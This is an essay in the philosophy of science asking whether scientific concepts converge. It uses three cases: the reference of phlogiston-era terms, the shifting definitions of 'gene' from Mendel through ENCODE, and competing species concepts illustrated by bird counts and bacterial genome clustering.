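Philip Kitcher argued that the reference of a term like "dephlogisticated air" varied from one use to another. When Priestley described how it felt to breathe the gas, he was talking about oxygen, because that was what he had in his lungs. When he used the same words to mean air without phlogiston, they referred to nothing. Kitcher's account explains how Priestley could report true discoveries in the language of a false theory. It also relies on hindsight, because an interpreter must know about oxygen to sort Priestley's uses, while Priestley saw only one meaning.

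Schurz holds that "dephlogistication" referred indirectly to giving up electrons. Ladyman (2009), in *Structural Realism versus Standard Scientific Realism*, agrees that some central terms of phlogiston theory can count as referring, but denies that much depends on it. He thinks the theory correctly described part of the causal or lawlike structure of the world, and that realists should defend this claim instead of arguing over reference. Ladyman's position suits the case better, because philosophers can agree about which reactions chemists had classed together correctly even though they still disagree about the terms. Rivat, for example, still uses phlogiston as an example of a term that seems to refer to nothing real.

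### Whether chemists gave up phlogiston too early

Chang argues that the evidence of the 1780s did not clearly favour Lavoisier. Cavendish pointed out that combining a body with dephlogisticated air comes to the same thing as removing its phlogiston and adding water. He concluded that "it will be very difficult to determine by experiment" which account was true, and kept phlogiston. Chang also lists many chemists who resisted Lavoisier or accepted only part of his theory. In 1800 Joseph Banks, the president of the Royal Society, told the astronomer William Herschel that the French system "already totters on its base".

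In his 2012 book *Is Water H2O?*, Chang added that chemists lost something by abandoning phlogiston. He thinks that if they had kept developing both theories, they might have understood chemical energy sooner and discovered the electron earlier, since many had suspected a connection between phlogiston and electricity.

Kusch disputes both the history and the speculation. By a count he cites, 45 French authors had accepted the main points of Lavoisier's theory by 1789, another 24 did so in the 1790s, and only six held out. Three of the chemists on Chang's list had died by 1786. Another, Claude-Louis Berthollet, disagreed with Lavoisier about acids but was one of his closest allies. Martinus van Marum, the leading expert on the links between electricity and phlogiston, decided in 1785 that Lavoisier's system suited his research better.

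Kusch also denies that there was a single phlogiston theory for chemists to keep. Richard Kirwan thought inflammable air combined with dephlogisticated air to make fixed air (carbon dioxide) at low temperatures, while Cavendish thought the two gases made water. Kirwan gave up phlogiston in 1791 because he knew of no decisive experiment in his favour. In Germany, phlogiston's defenders rested their case on the claim that fresh mercury calx gives off no oxygen when heated. In 1793 Sigismund Hermbstädt heated fresh calx, some of it supplied by his opponents, in front of more than a dozen witnesses. He obtained oxygen equal in weight to what the calx had lost, and the opposition soon collapsed.

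Hermbstädt's result refuted the German version of the theory but not Cavendish's, which also implied that the calx would give off this gas. Chang therefore seems right that one version remained defensible. Kusch replies that chemists could not settle everything by experiment and reasonably considered which investigators had proved reliable. That can justify a chemist's choice of theory, but agreement reached this way is poor evidence that nature forces investigators towards one set of concepts.

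If Chang were right about the electron, chemists who kept phlogiston would have arrived at the same particle by a different route, which would strengthen the case for convergence, but nobody can test this. J. J. Thomson identified the electron in 1897 by studying rays in vacuum tubes, not by trying to explain calcination. The electron therefore gave chemists an independent reason to keep an idea they had inherited from the phlogiston theory, that smelting reverses calcination. This is good evidence for convergence on a relation. The same history counts against convergence on the things related, since two generations of able chemists agreed that metals contained a substance that does not exist.

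## The gene: one term divided among several concepts

Chemists gave up phlogiston, but biologists have kept the word "gene" for more than a century while repeatedly changing its meaning. At first it meant whatever parents pass on that makes their offspring differ in some trait. Today it more often means a stretch of DNA that a cell uses to make a particular molecule. The two definitions refer to the same thing in many cases but not all. Molecular biologists also disagree about where one gene ends and the next begins.

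### From Mendel's factors to enzymes

Gregor Mendel reported in 1866 that crossing tall and short pea plants does not produce plants of medium height. He supposed that each plant carries a pair of hereditary factors for a character and passes one of them to each offspring. Crossing two hybrids then gives about three tall plants for every short one. When two characters depend on separate pairs of factors, the four combinations appear in the ratio 9:3:3:1. Breeders could therefore infer the number of factors from the proportions of the offspring, without knowing what a factor was.

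Mendel chose traits that take sharply distinct forms. The historian Gregory Radick thinks genetics could have developed without starting from such traits. Human height varies continuously, but R. A. Fisher showed in 1918 that one can treat such a trait as the effect of many factors that each contribute equally. Griffiths and Stotz, in *Genes in the Postgenomic Era*, call such genes instrumental. Geneticists used them to calculate and did not have to believe that exactly those factors existed.

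Wilhelm Johannsen introduced the word "gene" in 1909. *What is a gene, post-ENCODE?* (Gerstein and colleagues, 2007) traces it to "pangene", Hugo de Vries's term for the particles in Darwin's theory of heredity. Biologists had given up that theory when they adopted the shortened word.

Thomas Hunt Morgan and his students located genes on chromosomes, the threadlike bodies in the cell nucleus. In breeding experiments with fruit flies, they found that offspring tend to inherit some mutations together, and they explained this by placing genes in a line along each chromosome. When egg cells form, matching chromosomes exchange segments, and the farther apart two genes are, the more often an exchange separates them. In 1913, Alfred Sturtevant used how often genes were separated to map six of them on one chromosome. Geneticists later matched such maps to the visible bands on giant chromosomes in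 the flies' salivary glands. Breeding and microscopy therefore gave the same arrangement of genes, which is strong evidence that the maps described something real.

A gene was now a place on a chromosome, and geneticists counted two genes when an exchange could separate two mutations. The count depended partly on how many flies they bred. In *Genes*, Kitcher (1982) gives the example of the mutations for white and eosin eyes. Sturtevant never saw them separate and classed them as versions of one gene, but a larger experiment would probably have separated them.

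Morgan's group did not think a single gene produced a whole character. Sturtevant explained in 1915 that a "gene for pink eyes" accounts for the difference between a pink-eyed fly and a normal one, but that many other genes also help to produce the colour. Morgan later said that it made no difference to his experiments whether genes were material particles or hypothetical units.

George Beadle and Edward Tatum wanted to find what a gene does first, before it affects visible traits such as eyes or wings. In 1941 they reported mutations in the bread mould *Neurospora* that blocked single steps in its chemistry. This suggested that each gene directs the production of one enzyme, a protein that speeds up a particular reaction. Biologists later revised this to one polypeptide (a chain of amino acids) per gene, because some enzymes contain several different chains. They could now count genes by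 their products instead of by crossing mutants.

### Benzer's experiments

By the early 1950s biologists had good evidence that genes consist of DNA. In 1953 James Watson and Francis Crick worked out its structure, two strands of units called nucleotides, paired across the strands. Seymour Benzer then measured how finely an exchange between two pieces of DNA could divide a gene. He used T4, a virus that infects bacteria, and T4 mutants damaged in a region called rII. These mutants multiply in some strains of bacteria but not in a strain called K, where normal T4 multiplies easily.

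Benzer tested whether two mutations damage the same unit of function by infecting K with both mutants at once, which geneticists call a complementation test. Suppose that rII contains two units, A and B, and that the virus needs the products of both to multiply in K. If one mutant has a damaged A and the other a damaged B, each supplies the product that the other lacks, and both multiply. If A is damaged in both mutants, neither can supply A's product, and few or no new viruses appear.

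The control puts both mutations in one virus and adds a normal virus, which supplies both products wherever the mutations are. Geneticists call this arrangement cis, and they call the arrangement with one mutation in each virus trans. Benzer named the unit of function a cistron after these two terms. The rII mutations fell into two cistrons, apart from deletions long enough to damage both.

Next he took two viruses that both had damage in A, infected a strain that supports the mutants with both at once, and spread their offspring on K. Only a normal virus could multiply there, so growth showed that the two damaged copies had exchanged segments inside A to produce an intact one. The method could detect extremely rare exchanges, but among the pairs of mutants that recombined at all, the lowest frequency was about 1 or 2 in 10,000. This suggested that he had reached a segment too small for an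 exchange to divide.

Later measurements make it possible to convert that frequency into a length. T4 has about 169,000 base pairs of DNA, and its genetic map is about 1,500 units long, where one unit corresponds to 1% recombination over short distances. A frequency of 2 in 10,000 is 0.02 units, so the length is

(0.02 / 1,500) × 169,000 ≈ 2 base pairs.

Benzer estimated the size of a mutation by comparing distances on the map. If mutation 2 lies between mutations 1 and 3, the distance from 1 to 3 is longer than the distances from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3 combined, and the difference is the length of mutation 2. He named the smallest unit of mutation the muton and the smallest unit of recombination the recon.

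| Unit | What defines it | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Recon | The smallest segment that an exchange cannot divide | At most about 2 base pairs |
| Muton | The smallest segment whose alteration produces a mutant | At most about 5 base pairs |
| Cistron | The segment that the complementation test treats as one unit | About 2,200 base pairs for A and 940 for B, by later sequencing |

By 1961 Benzer had found more than 300 separate mutation sites in the two cistrons. The chemistry of DNA explained these results, because a mutation can change a single nucleotide and an exchange can occur between neighbouring nucleotides. Griffiths and Stotz recount that biologists identified the gene with the cistron and made little use of the other two terms.

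As Kitcher points out, most classical geneticists already believed that a mutation changes only part of a gene. This corrects part of the account philosophers often give, in which Benzer's work showed that three supposedly identical units were different. Benzer's more important result was that exchanges happen inside units of function, which some classical geneticists had denied. Because of that result, geneticists had to choose between two established ways of counting genes.

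The complementation test did not settle the matter permanently either. Some mutations are "leaky", meaning the altered protein still partly works. If two leaky mutations affect the same protein, a cell with one of each may look normal, and the test will wrongly assign them to different genes. Geneticists can avoid this by examining the protein instead of the organism's visible traits, but then they are no longer using the classical test. Benzer used non-leaky mutations, so his two cistrons do correspond to two proteins.

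### DNA that does not divide neatly

In the 1960s biologists worked out how cells use DNA to make proteins. A cell copies part of the DNA into RNA, a similar molecule, and reads the RNA three nucleotides at a time. Each triplet specifies an amino acid or marks the end of the chain. Biologists came to define a gene as an open reading frame, a run of triplets between a start signal and a stop signal. Computers could search DNA sequences for these runs and count them. For a while, the gene studied in breeding experiments and the gene studied in chemistry seemed to be the same well-defined thing.

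Exceptions soon accumulated. Some genes overlap, because a cell can read the same DNA from different starting points or from opposite strands. A gene can also lie entirely inside another, in a stretch that does not code for the larger gene's protein.

Biologists discovered splicing in 1977. In animals, plants and fungi, cells often cut segments called introns out of an RNA copy of DNA and join the remaining segments, called exons. In alternative splicing, a cell makes several proteins from one stretch of DNA by joining different selections of exons. Biologists could call this stretch one gene with several products, or count a separate, overlapping gene for each product.

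Trans-splicing creates the opposite difficulty. Cells join pieces of RNA from separate stretches of DNA, sometimes on different chromosomes, and make one protein from the result. If a gene must produce a whole protein, the separate stretches together form one scattered gene. But one of them may also produce a protein by itself, which is a reason to count it as a gene too.

Some RNA molecules function without being translated into protein. For example, RNA from the human gene *XIST* helps switch off one of the two X chromosomes in female cells. *XIST* has no open reading frame for a useful protein, so a search for such frames would miss it.

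### Definitions after ENCODE

The ENCODE project, which aimed to catalogue the working parts of the human genome, reported on the first 1% of the genome in 2007. Gerstein and colleagues describe how the results made boundaries between genes harder to draw. Only about half of the processed RNA came from DNA that existing catalogues listed as genes. In more than half of the 399 well-known protein-coding regions examined, copying into RNA sometimes started upstream of the known starting point, and some copies began two or three genes away. If biologists treated all DNA with overlapping RNA copies as one gene, large parts of a chromosome would merge into single genes.

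Gerstein and colleagues therefore started from the finished products and proposed defining a gene as a "union of genomic sequences encoding a coherent set of potentially overlapping functional products". To apply the definition, a biologist takes all the working proteins from a region and marks the DNA that codes for each. Proteins whose marked DNA overlaps belong to one gene. The biologist repeats the procedure separately for working RNAs. Introns and the regions that control a gene's activity are not part of the gene.

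The blog Sandwalk (2007) replies to this proposal with a simpler definition, in which a gene is a DNA sequence that a cell copies into RNA to make a functional product. This definition includes introns, because the cell copies them before cutting them out. The gene for the same protein can therefore be 2,000 base pairs long under the proposal and 50,000 under Sandwalk's definition. Both definitions also require deciding which products are functional, which is difficult because some RNA may be made by accident and have no effect.

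Gerstein and colleagues required that anything biologists had previously called a gene should remain one as far as possible. Some of the resulting continuity is therefore deliberate, as with the policy that Putnam described in physics.

### One locus and two counts

The human region *CDKN2A* can be counted as one gene or two, depending on the definition. It produces two proteins that help restrain cell division, p16 and ARF. The RNAs for both contain a shared segment, but the cell reads it from different starting points, so the proteins have unrelated sequences. For example, the invented sequence GCATGGC contains GCA and TGG when read from the first letter, which specify alanine and tryptophan, but CAT and GGC when read from the second, which specify histidine and glycine.

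*CDKN2A* contains two genes if biologists count one for each unrelated protein, but only one if they combine all overlapping protein-coding DNA. Gerstein and colleagues favour one, because a single mutation in the shared segment can alter both proteins. The standard databases also list one. But according to Griffiths and Stotz, biologists usually record two overlapping genes when the products are very different, so ordinary practice does not settle the count.

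Classical and molecular methods can also give different gene counts for the same region. In fruit flies, a region called *achaete-scute* affects bristle growth. According to the philosopher Marcel Weber, whom Brigandt cites in *The Dynamics of Scientific Concepts*, breeding studies in the 1970s suggested that the region contained five genes, but molecular studies in the 1980s found four that accounted for the same observations. Weber concluded that geneticists had been tracking several overlapping kinds of thing and that the reference of "gene" had gradually shifted from one to another.

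Counts for the whole human genome look more settled. Gerstein and colleagues put the number of protein-coding genes at about 21,000 in 2007, and the late 2024 release of GENCODE, a standard catalogue of human genes, listed about 19,400. Part of this stability comes from a convention. The rules of a well-known bet on the number of human genes, for instance, counted all alternatively spliced products of a gene as one gene, however different the proteins. Counts of genes for RNA are much less settled. GENCODE added nearly 18,000 genes for long RNAs in 2024, after researchers used better methods to read RNA molecules from end to end.

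### What biologists mean by the word

Philosophers have mostly inferred the different meanings of "gene" from publications. For *How Biologists Conceptualize Genes* (2004), Stotz, Griffiths and Knight instead gave biologists at the University of Sydney a questionnaire about genes and compared the answers from different fields. The results tentatively supported some of their hypotheses about how the fields differ. Because the sample came from a single university, the survey is better evidence that such differences exist than of how common they are.

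A follow-up survey included specific cases of complicated gene expression. *Tracking the Shift to 'Postgenomics'* (Stotz, Bostanci and Griffiths 2004) discusses some of them. Such cases are a better test than asking for a definition, because two biologists can give the same textbook definition and still count different numbers of genes in one stretch of DNA.

### One concept or several

Kitcher thinks that geneticists were talking about pieces of chromosomes from the beginning, even when some of them doubted that genes were on chromosomes, but that they changed how they divided the chromosome. He extends his account of Priestley's "dephlogisticated air" to the gene, arguing that a community has several ways of fixing what a word refers to on a given occasion. For "gene", these included breeding results, the complementation test and the production of an enzyme. New discoveries added some ways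 and removed others, so the reference could shift even as biologists came to understand the material better.

On this view, there is no single correct way to divide a chromosome into units of function. The units range from one triplet to long regions whose products together shape a visible character. Kitcher does not think this creates much confusion, because biologists can always restate a disputed claim in terms of DNA. He suggests that in molecular research, "there is only molecular biology of the genetic material". Kitcher's account fits *CDKN2A* well, since biologists who count one gene and those who count two agree about every nucleotide. Their concepts differ, but each can be translated into the other, so the case still counts as convergence.

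The philosopher Kenneth Waters finds more unity in molecular biology, arguing that "gene" works like a formula with blanks. A gene is always a gene for a particular sequence in a particular product, at some stage of its production and in some kind of cell. In *CDKN2A*, the gene for p16 is one set of nucleotides and the gene for ARF is another. The gene for the uncut RNA that leads to p16 is longer than either, because it includes introns. Biologists can't count the genes in the region until they fill in the blanks, but they have little left to dispute once they do.

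Griffiths and Stotz find some evidence for Waters's account in the use of the word "exon". Biologists used to restrict it to segments that code for protein. If the meaning of such terms depends on the product of interest, then "exon" should have broadened as more researchers studied RNA for its own sake. In early 2005, Griffiths and Stotz found 26 definitions online, of which 16 kept the old restriction, 5 had dropped it and 5 were unclear. The numbers are small, but the change is in the direction Waters's account predicts. His formula does not explain everything, however. It treats every product separately, while biologists usually group similar products under one gene. Some cells also alter individual letters of the RNA, so the DNA does not always fully determine the product's sequence.

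Waters's formula covers only molecular genes, and he accepts that biologists also use a classical concept, in which differences between genes cause differences between organisms. Lenny Moss, another philosopher, thinks much confusion comes from treating the two concepts as one. People speak of "the gene for breast cancer", meaning any inherited variant that greatly raises the risk. But the molecular gene *BRCA1* codes for a protein that helps repair DNA, and everyone has a version of it. Hundreds of different changes to *BRCA1* can raise the risk, so the phrase doesn't refer to a single DNA sequence.

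The ability to digest milk in adulthood shows the difference between the two concepts more clearly. Many people of European descent have it because a variant of one nucleotide keeps their cells producing the enzyme lactase after childhood. People inherit the ability much as Mendel's peas inherited tallness, so in the classical sense there is a gene for it. But the nucleotide lies about 14,000 base pairs from the DNA that codes for lactase, in an intron of a neighbouring gene that has nothing to do with milk. A molecular biologist would call it part of a regulatory region.

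Griffiths and Stotz argue that biology needs both concepts for this reason. Evolutionary biologists have to include any inherited difference that affects survival, whether or not it codes for a product. To the instrumental gene they add the "nominal" gene, a DNA sequence with an entry in a database, and the "postgenomic" gene, any collection of DNA elements that a cell uses together to make a product. The nominal gene is mainly a way of naming sequences so that researchers know they are discussing the same one. The difference between the instrumental and postgenomic genes is more substantial, and the case of milk shows that Waters's formula cannot remove it.

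### The aims that a concept serves

To explain why the concepts separated, Brigandt adds a third component to the usual account of a concept's content. Besides a term's reference and definition, he includes its epistemic goal, which is what scientists are trying to achieve by using it. Classical geneticists wanted to predict how organisms inherit characters, whereas molecular biologists want to explain how cells make particular products from DNA. A definition that refers only to visible differences is useless for the second task, because it leaves out the sequence that determines the product.

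The same idea provides a way to judge whether a new definition is an improvement. Before Darwin, anatomists called the human arm and the whale's flipper homologous because they occupy corresponding positions in the body and develop in similar ways. Later biologists defined homology by descent from the same structure in a common ancestor. Anatomists were still trying to describe and classify animals, and Brigandt concludes that they had a good reason to change the definition because the new one helped them do this better.

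The gene is harder to judge in this way because the goal changed between the 1920s and the 1970s. Brigandt answers that the change was gradual. That may explain why each step was reasonable, but it does not show that the molecular concept is a better version of the classical one. In *How Are Biology Concepts Used and Transformed?*, he points out that population geneticists and some medical researchers still use the classical concept. If molecular biologists had simply improved on it, these groups would probably have switched to the molecular concept.

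Within molecular biology the goal has been more stable, and there the history does look like refinement. Biologists revised the definition of a gene as an open reading frame because it could not account for some products that cells make, such as working RNAs and proteins from spliced segments. They still differ over definitions, partly because some study RNA and others study proteins, but they can convert between their gene counts, and the remaining choice is often just about how to count.

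Mendel's abstraction failed in one respect, because no single unit is at once what breeders follow through generations, what recombination leaves intact, and what a cell uses to make one product. But the ratios and maps still hold under the conditions that classical geneticists studied, and DNA explains why, so the abstraction was not a mistake like phlogiston. Different methods led biologists to the same hereditary material and the same order along it, but not to one best way of dividing it into genes. The evidence suggests that other investigators would divide it the same way only if they also wanted the concept for the same purpose.

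## Species: several concepts in use at once

Biologists changed the meaning of "gene" over a century, but they use several concepts of species at once. In October 2026 the American Ornithological Society split the great egret, a large white heron, into two species, one in the Americas and one in the rest of its range. According to Birdfolio's *American Egret* (2026), a guide for birdwatchers, the shared world checklist still listed it as one species. The two populations live on opposite sides of the oceans and rarely meet, so nobody can observe whether they would interbreed.

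### Four ways to draw a line

Biologists have proposed more than thirty definitions of a species. Most are versions of these four:

- On the morphological concept, organisms belong to one species if they share a form that differs consistently from the forms of other species.
- On the biological concept, which Ernst Mayr defined in 1942, a species is a group of populations that interbreed in nature, or could, and that do not interbreed with other such groups.
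- On the phylogenetic concept, a species is the smallest population with its own line of descent that one can reliably tell apart from all others by an inherited trait.
- On the ecological concept, which Leigh Van Valen proposed in 1976, a species is a lineage with its own way of living, such as a distinct diet or habitat.

Form is the easiest criterion to check, but it can make one species look like two, or several look like one. Carl Linnaeus, who founded the modern system of naming species, described the male and female mallard as separate species. Early twentieth-century malaria researchers treated several mosquito species as one, *Anopheles maculipennis*, and could not understand why some parts of Europe were full of it but free of malaria. The adults look alike, but the species lay differently patterned eggs, and only some bite people often enough to spread the disease.

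The biological concept explains why those mosquitoes stay distinct, but it doesn't apply to organisms that reproduce without sex. Zoologists have never found a male bdelloid rotifer, a microscopic freshwater animal, yet they have named hundreds of bdelloid species. Even in sexual animals, interbreeding does not always mark out a single group. Greenish warblers live in a ring of populations around the Tibetan Plateau. Neighbouring populations interbreed most of the way round, but where the two ends of the ring meet in Siberia, the birds sing different songs and rarely mate. The ends behave as two species, although the chain between them has no obvious place to divide it. (A genetic study in 2014 found signs of past breaks in the chain, so the ring is less perfect than textbooks suggested.)

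Hybrid zones are another difficulty. All-black carrion crows and grey-bodied hooded crows interbreed where their ranges meet in Europe, but the hybrids have stayed within a narrow band. On a strict reading of Mayr's rule, the two crows are one species, and ornithologists have changed their minds more than once about whether to separate them.

*New perspectives on the nature of species* recommends the phylogenetic concept partly because it works for separated populations like the egrets. A biologist only has to find a consistent difference and doesn't have to guess whether the birds would mate. But with enough DNA, a biologist can find some difference between almost any two isolated populations, so someone must decide which differences count.

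The ecological concept suits oaks, many of which hybridise but keep to different soils. It fails for the black-bellied seedcracker, an African finch with a large-billed form that specialises on hard seeds and a small-billed form that prefers soft ones. The two forms mate freely and can hatch in the same nest.

### How the choice changes the count

*The impact of species concept on biodiversity studies* (Agapow et al., 2004) collected published cases in which taxonomists had classified the same group of organisms under a phylogenetic concept and under some other concept. The phylogenetic surveys recognised 48% more species. Dividing the same number of organisms among more species leaves the average species with about a third fewer members (1/1.48 ≈ 0.68), so more species look endangered. The 48% figure may overstate the effect for a typical group, since taxonomists are more likely to re-examine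 groups they suspect of containing hidden variety.

Barrowclough, Cracraft and colleagues (2016), in *How Many Kinds of Birds Are There and Why Does It Matter?*, avoided that problem with a random sample. They drew 200 species from a traditional list of 9,159 and examined museum specimens of each from different regions. They split a species if its populations differed in at least one definite feature of plumage or shape and either lived apart or changed from one form to the other within a narrow zone. Differences in average size or shade did not count. This rule turned the 200 species into 394, an average of 1.97 each. For all birds, that gives about 18,000 species, with a 95% confidence interval of 15,845 to 20,470.

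The confidence interval doesn't account for possible differences in how researchers apply the rule. Three of the researchers each examined a third of the sample and found averages of 1.66, 1.77 and 2.48 species per traditional species. Applied to the whole list, these averages would give 15,200, 16,200 and 22,700 species. Barrowclough and colleagues report that the three sets did not differ significantly, and conclude that taxonomists will apply the rule fairly consistently. But each researcher examined different birds, so the comparison can't show whether two people would divide the same traditional species in the same way.

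Barrowclough and colleagues also surveyed genetic studies of 437 species and found an average of 2.4 distinct groups in each. These studies used mitochondrial DNA, which animals normally inherit only from their mothers and which can have a different history from the rest of the genome. They concede that geneticists tend to choose species in which they expect interesting variation. They conclude that the current list underestimates bird diversity by at least a factor of two. This conclusion depends on their view that phylogenetic species are the right unit to count, which a supporter of Mayr would deny.

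The same figures show a good deal of agreement. The phylogenetic rule left 59% of the traditional species whole. Nearly all the extra species came from the remaining 82, which contained on average between three and four phylogenetic species each. When the rule changed the old groups, it usually subdivided them and seldom redrew their boundaries.

Ornithologists can disagree even when they use the same species concept. By 2025 they had four widely used world checklists. AviList (2025), the unified list that replaces them, recognises 11,131 species and settles more than 1,000 conflicts between the older lists, equal to about 9% of the species. AviList (2026) describes how a committee drawn partly from the teams behind the older lists debated and decided each conflict. The eBird (2025) taxonomy is now almost fully aligned with AviList, and its 2025 revision gained 40 species by splitting and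 lost 18 by merging. The committee's purpose was to give everyone the same names, so its consensus is poor evidence that nature determines the number of species. The older lists' existing agreement on most species is better evidence, though their compilers had read much of the same literature.

### Gaps between bacterial genomes

Bacteria are a hard test for the existence of species. They reproduce by dividing and sometimes pick up genes from distant relatives, so their variation might be continuous. Microbiologists check this by measuring average nucleotide identity, the percentage of DNA letters that match in the parts two genomes share.

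Jain, Rodriguez-R and colleagues (2018), in *High throughput ANI analysis of 90K prokaryotic genomes reveals clear species boundaries*, compared about 90,000 genomes of bacteria and archaea with one another by average nucleotide identity (ANI). Of the 8 billion comparisons, 680 million scored at least 76%, and the rest were between more distant relatives. Only 2.5% of those 680 million scores fell between 83% and 95%, while most lay in one peak below this range or another above it. Of the pairs with the same species name, 98.5% scored at least 95%, and 93.1% of the pairs above 95% had the same name.

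The match with names is partly circular, because microbiologists have for decades used a similar threshold from an older laboratory test to help assign names. The gap itself is not circular, but it could come from the choice of genomes, since laboratories have sequenced thousands of very similar strains of a few disease-causing bacteria. When Jain and colleagues sampled five genomes from each of 750 species, the gap became less pronounced.

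Murray, Gao and Wu (2021) showed in *Re-evaluating the evidence for a universal genetic boundary among microbial species* how sampling close relatives could create an apparent boundary. They simulated a family tree of 3,000 genomes whose branches split at a constant rate, so it had no natural clusters. The number of genome pairs fell smoothly as similarity rose, but a second peak appeared when they gave just 30 of the genomes two very close relatives each. Even before that change, only 0.11% of the comparisons fell between 83% and 95% similarity, compared with 0.21% in the real data. Distant relatives of any genome greatly outnumber close ones, so the middle range always contains few pairs.

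They also reanalyzed the real genomes. Choosing two genomes at random from each of 397 species produced two peaks, but choosing the two least similar genomes from each species flattened the upper peak. In a set of 3,000 genomes chosen for diversity, the 95% rule identified only 73.4% of same-species pairs, and 83.3% of the pairs it grouped together had the same species name.

Rodriguez-R, Jain and colleagues (2021) replied that choosing the least similar pair itself biases the sample, since it favours mislabelled or contaminated genomes. Their better argument uses DNA taken directly from seawater or soil. Researchers match each fragment of this DNA against a reference genome, and usually find many fragments above 95% identity and few between 85% and 95%. Nobody has chosen which strains to sequence, so laboratory preferences cannot explain the shortage.

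Murray and colleagues are right that two peaks in a database do not establish a boundary, and they acknowledge that their simulation doesn't rule one out. The environmental samples make it likely that most bacteria form clusters, but the edges of those clusters vary. Rodriguez-R and colleagues put the boundary at 90–92% identity for some marine microbes, while strains of the anthrax bacterium are more than 99% identical. One group of deep-sea archaea forms a distinct population at each depth, yet genomes pooled from all depths would show a continuous range of identity from 89% to nearly 100%.

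Konstantinidis (2023), in *Sequence‐discrete species for prokaryotes and other microbes*, accepts that organisms between the clusters are common, but says they seem ecologically different enough to be separate species. This may be correct, but if every intermediate becomes a new species, it is hard to see what evidence could count against the clusters.

Bacteria also cluster at more than one level. *An ANI gap within bacterial species* reports that, within most of the species examined, relatively few pairs of genomes are between 99.2% and 99.8% identical. *The Population Structure of Pseudomonas aeruginosa Is Characterized by Genetic Isolation* describes 739 samples of a bacterium that infects people. Average identity is 99.3% and 99.2% within the bacterium's two main groups and 98.76% between them. The 95% rule places both groups in one species, but they appear to be independent lineages.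 Genome comparisons reveal both levels of grouping but don't determine which should be called "species".

### The grey zone

In animals, the concepts conflict most while one population is splitting into two. Roux, Fraïsse and colleagues (2016), in *Shedding Light on the Grey Zone of Speciation*, studied 61 pairs of populations or species at different stages of this process. They measured net divergence, the average genetic difference between two populations minus the average difference within them. For example, if DNA differs at 1.5% of positions between two populations and at 1% within each, the net divergence is 0.5%. They also tested which history of gene exchange best explained each pair's DNA.

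The pairs generally behaved as one species below 0.5% and as two above 2%. In the grey zone between these figures, taxonomists often disagree, and many pairs exchange some parts of the genome but not others. The 61 pairs were not a random sample of animals, so they can't show how common such cases are, but they do show that the uncertain range has limits. Most biologists would probably classify pairs well outside it the same way, whichever concept they preferred.

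Populations do not all move through the grey zone in one direction. *Ten years of demographic modelling of divergence and speciation in the sea* applied the same thresholds to marine pairs and found, at every level of divergence, pairs that had separated and later met again. Gene exchange also does not always erase a distinction. *The genomic landscape at a late stage of stickleback speciation* describes Japan Sea and Pacific sticklebacks, whose genomes remain very different although the two still interbreed.

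### Pluralists, clusters and individuals

Pluralists hold that one domain can have several legitimate classifications, with no single correct one. The philosopher Marc Ereshefsky argues for this view on the grounds that different causal processes (interbreeding, natural selection in a shared environment and common descent) bind organisms into groups that do not always coincide. In 1992 he proposed replacing the general word "species" with more specific ones such as "biospecies", "ecospecies" and "phylospecies". Philip Kitcher argued in 1984 that biologists need different groupings for explaining how organisms work now and for tracing their history.

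John Dupré extends pluralism beyond science and calls his position promiscuous realism. He holds that everyday classifications can also pick out real similarities. Timber merchants, for example, use "cedar" for several distantly related trees with fragrant wood that resists rot. Microbiologists similarly use *Shigella* for certain bacteria that cause dysentery. The name is useful to doctors, but it doesn't match ancestry, because these strains evolved several times within *E. coli*. Pairs of one *Shigella* and one *E. coli* account for most of the mismatches between names and the 95% rule in Jain's data. Pluralism still requires a grouping to be useful for predicting or explaining something, and most arbitrary collections of organisms are not. This is a reply to the usual complaint that pluralism admits too many classifications.

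Boyd, a defender of convergent realism, proposed that natural kinds are homeostatic property clusters, which are sets of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. No single property is essential, so a tiger with three legs is still a tiger. In a species, the mechanisms include interbreeding, inherited patterns of development and selection. Boyd's account explains why a biologist who dissects a few robins can predict the anatomy of the rest, and why the boundaries of a species are blurred where the mechanisms are weak. It also gives a reason to expect convergence, since noticing the clusters helps anyone who wants to make such predictions.

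But members of one species can be less alike than members of different species. A caterpillar looks more like another species' caterpillar than like the butterfly it will become. Boyd's supporters can answer that the cluster includes facts about how one stage develops into another. This is reasonable, though descent then determines much of the grouping that similarity was supposed to determine.

Michael Ghiselin in 1974 and David Hull in 1978 argued, more radically, that a species is an individual rather than a kind. They saw each species as a single thing spread out in space and time, with organisms as its parts. Any atom with 79 protons is gold, wherever it forms, but a bird exactly like a dodo that evolved on another planet would not be a dodo, because it would belong to a different line of descent. Species also evolve, so a species need not keep any particular set of traits.

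Kitcher's counterexample was an all-female species of whiptail lizard that arose when two other species hybridised. If it died out and the same two species produced it again, biologists might well say the old species had returned. The example is persuasive for these lizards, but few animal species arise this way.

If Ghiselin and Hull are right, "dodo" names a particular thing, as "Napoleon" does, rather than a kind of thing, as "gold" does. Two naturalists who both recognise dodos then agree about a piece of the Earth's history. The abstraction they might converge on is the general concept of a species, which biologists dispute.

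### One concept behind the rest

The zoologist Kevin de Queiroz thinks the rival definitions describe one thing. In *A Unified Concept of Species and Its Consequences* (2005), he points out that they all treat species as segments of lineages, populations that continue through time by reproduction. They differ over what else a lineage needs, such as a distinguishing trait or an inability to breed with others. He requires only that the lineage evolve separately, and treats the other criteria as evidence of separation. In *Ernst Mayr and the modern concept of species*, he therefore classes Mayr's criterion, reproductive isolation, as a property that a species may or may not have.

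He explains the disagreement by pointing out that populations diverge in stages. After a population divides, the two parts might first acquire different plumage, then different habits, and only much later lose the ability to interbreed. In other cases the order is different. Until both parts have all these properties, biologists who rely on different ones will disagree about whether there are two species. This fits the bird counts, in which phylogenetic species mostly fall within biological ones, as we would expect if plumage usually diverges before interbreeding becomes impossible.

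The proposal resolves some disputes. Under it, Conix explains in *Consensus and a Unified Species Paradigm*, the older concepts become ways of detecting independent evolution, and the best one varies by group. Mating calls may be the best guide in one group and genetic clusters in another. Two ornithologists who disagree about whether song or plumage defines a warbler species can treat both as evidence. Their classification becomes a hypothesis that new data may overturn.

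However, separation has no natural threshold. It can be temporary, as with fish in neighbouring ponds that evolve separately until the next flood joins the ponds. It can also be partial, as with the two sticklebacks, which evolve separately in most of the genome but not all of it. De Queiroz accepts that a separate lineage can be a species even if nobody can tell it apart from others, which could make the number of species enormous. Anyone who wants a shorter list must specify how complete or lasting the separation has to be, and the obvious way to do so is to use the traits in the older definitions.

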